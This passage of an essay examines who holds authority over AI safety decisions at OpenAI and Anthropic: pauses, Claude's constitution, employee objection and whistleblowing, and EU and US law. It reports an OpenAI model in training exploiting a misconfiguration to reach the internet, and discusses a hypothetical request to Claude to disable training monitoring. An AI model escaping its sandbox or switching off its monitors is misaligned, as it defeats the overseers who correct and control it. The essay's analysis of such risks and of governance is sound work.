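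Anthropic's chief executive makes a vaguer promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that he believes safe AI is possible and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", but he doesn't explain who "we" are. If he alone changed his mind, he would still have to persuade the people who share his authority, and if half the research staff changed theirs, nothing in the policy would make the company stop. The sentence is best read as a prediction about Anthropic by someone with unusual influence over whether it comes true.

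On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training used a misconfiguration to get limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later presented the pause as a costly choice made without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

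Under almost any theory on which companies can make decisions, the pause was OpenAI's decision. The company used its authority over the work, and employees who thought the pause unnecessary had to stop too. Velasquez would attribute the decision to the executives who gave the order, but he would agree that the 1,100 signatories didn't give it. The pause is better evidence of what OpenAI favours than an endorsement would be, because the company gave up 11 days of work.

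A single pause is not a standing measure, though. OpenAI paused after something had gone wrong, while prosecutors and the press were watching. Whether it would pause again under another chief executive, with less outside attention, depends on whether it writes down what should trigger a pause and who may order one.

On 30 November, without an incident to prompt it, Anthropic announced that it would hold back general releases of new advanced models and start training its next one in January instead of November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called such delays costly and said no safety risk had prompted this one. A company can therefore pause even after dropping a promise to do so, and Anthropic (2026) had said in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. But Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares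 rose on the news, so this pause is little evidence of what the company would do if investors strongly objected.

Both companies' pauses would be more useful if each could check the other's. OpenAI has proposed shared limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories, and InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify the ones OpenAI has published because they come from its internal code. Until someone solves this, a company that promises to slow down if others do will have to judge for itself whether they have.

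### Whose instructions Claude should follow

Anthropic also has to explain the difference between the company and its staff to its model, Claude. Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, describes how the company wants the model to think and behave. When the people who instruct Claude disagree about safety and oversight, the constitution gives the final say to Anthropic's official decision-making processes. Anthropic's reason is that present laws and norms make it responsible for training and overseeing Claude, and it doesn't claim to be especially wise.

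An individual employee at Anthropic doesn't get authority over safety decisions just by working there. Under the company's constitution for Claude, if someone at Anthropic tries to bypass the official processes for training or deploying the model, Claude should treat that person's instructions as illegitimate and stop helping.

An engineer might ask Claude to switch off the software that monitors a training run and say that the chief executive has approved it. A human colleague could check with someone first, but Claude may have only the message. If Claude obeyed anyone who claimed to speak for Anthropic, a single dishonest engineer, or a thief impersonating one, could use it against the company. If it followed only its own judgement, nobody could reliably correct it when that judgement was bad. Leaving the final decision to an official process avoids both problems. The constitution also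 says that Claude should be more suspicious of unverified requests to relax its caution than of requests to increase it.

The distinction applies to the chief executive too. When he approves a model together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, he is part of the official process, but if he asks for a secret change to Claude on his own, he may be acting only as an employee. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it recommends that developers whose models can automate research restrict the ability of staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", to evade the rules on using the models.

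Claude also needs some way to tell which processes are official. French's theory had the same difficulty with an organizational chart that nobody followed. If Anthropic's engineers have been changing the monitoring without approval for a year, and everyone knows it, a model that insists on the written procedure may be the only one still following it. Insisting on it would usually be good, but the procedure would not accurately describe how the company works.

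An official decision can still be wrong. The constitution lets Claude object and refuse to take part in something it thinks is seriously wrong, but not lie, sabotage the work or resist being shut down. Much like McDonald, who declined to sign the recommendation to launch *Challenger*, Claude can end its own contribution but can't stop others from going ahead.

### Work that nobody can refuse

When McDonald refused to sign, Thiokol had to find somebody who would. AI makes it easier to replace an employee who refuses, because a company can give the work to software. Anthropic reports that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development. People supervised that work, so the number of possible objectors has not necessarily fallen by a quarter. But someone who supervises ten pieces of work sees less of each than the ten people who once did them.

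Suppose a dangerous project needs twenty people, and each has a 10% chance of noticing the danger and objecting. If their reactions are independent, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Now suppose copies of one model replace fifteen of the people. The chance that at least one of the five remaining people objects is only 41%. If the model is as likely to object as a person, and all its copies react alike, the fifteen copies count as one extra person, and the chance of an objection rises to 47%.

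A model might be better than people at noticing danger. If it objected 60% of the time, the chance of at least one objection would be 76%, still lower than with the twenty people. But an objection from fifteen copies at once would be harder to ignore than one from a single nervous engineer. The company's ability to change the model is a worse problem. Executives may only have to retrain a model that refuses, whereas replacing a workforce that refuses requires hiring people, some of whom may refuse as well.

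Claude's constitution addresses this worry in discussing illegitimate seizures of power. Such seizures have needed many people to cooperate, and enough refusals could stop them, so Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of those many hands and likewise refuse to help. Involving many people, which troubled Thompson, also makes it difficult to do something terrible without anyone objecting.

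Employees can report misconduct as well as refuse to take part in it, and AI is a poorer substitute for them in reporting than in refusing. Anthropic plans to log all its important development work and have AI search the logs for alarming behaviour by people as well as machines, which could catch things that no colleague would have noticed. But the reports go to the company, so they help only when the people who receive them aren't the ones they concern. Claude's constitution says that a model might in principle be right to report serious misconduct to outsiders, but that Claude should practically rule this out for now, because Anthropic doesn't yet trust its judgement enough and mistakes could do great harm. That seems sensible, but it also means that every job Claude takes over removes somebody who might have gone to a regulator.

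The people who remain therefore need to know more and be freer to speak. Anthropic's policy lets staff report breaches anonymously, protects them from retaliation, and requires complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to go to a board member as well. It has no such rule for complaints about the chief executive, who shares the final decision, though Anthropic has a separate document on reporting. In July Anthropic also narrowed the group who can see unredacted Risk Reports, from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 employees. There may be good security reasons for this, but employees outside that group can't object to risks described only in the redacted passages.

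Outside evaluators could give employees someone else to talk to, but OpenAI's programme restricts these conversations. Apollo Research, one of the four organisations, can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. According to HeadTopics' repost of an NPR report, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches the evaluators, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Involving the company may help protect its secrets, but it will probably deter employees who are worried about their superiors.

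Anthropic now plans to wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on later models, Scripps News reports. The delay is meant to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, but it also gives someone time to read the test results and object.

### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models that sign it must say who oversees severe risks, which executives manage them, who advises and monitors those executives, and who checks that the risk management works. They must also give these people enough money, staff and information, and must not retaliate against workers who raise concerns.

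OpenAI assigns responsibility mainly by naming companies, so a regulator can identify which one to fine. OpenAI Ireland Limited must comply with the code, and its board oversees the risks for EU purposes. OpenAI OpCo LLC must comply with California's law. On who decides about deployment, the document refers readers to the older *Preparedness Framework*, which gives that decision to the chief executive or someone he designates.

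California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly addresses Hobbes's point that someone bound only to himself is not bound. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the internal governance to implement it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it can't release itself from a past breach.

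California can't necessarily enforce the safety policies that attract the most attention, including the one from which Anthropic removed its pledge. OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the document SB 53 requires, and says that its *Preparedness Framework* sometimes goes beyond the law. Anthropic also deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance document. A company has a reason to promise less in its compliance document, because it can be penalized for breaking those promises.

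SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable superior if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. Large developers must let these employees report anonymously inside the company and must update them monthly on their report. An engineer who discovers a danger outside her own job may not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected breaches of the law. Neither law covers Claude because it isn't an employee.

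Illinois' SB 315 adds audits, which are most useful where a company gives the auditor something definite to check. Anthropic already commissions a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether its decisions were good. An auditor can confirm that the right people approved a Risk Report. But if OpenAI's chief executive released a model without consulting the Safety Advisory Group, an auditor would have to report that he had followed the 2025 framework's rules on who decides.
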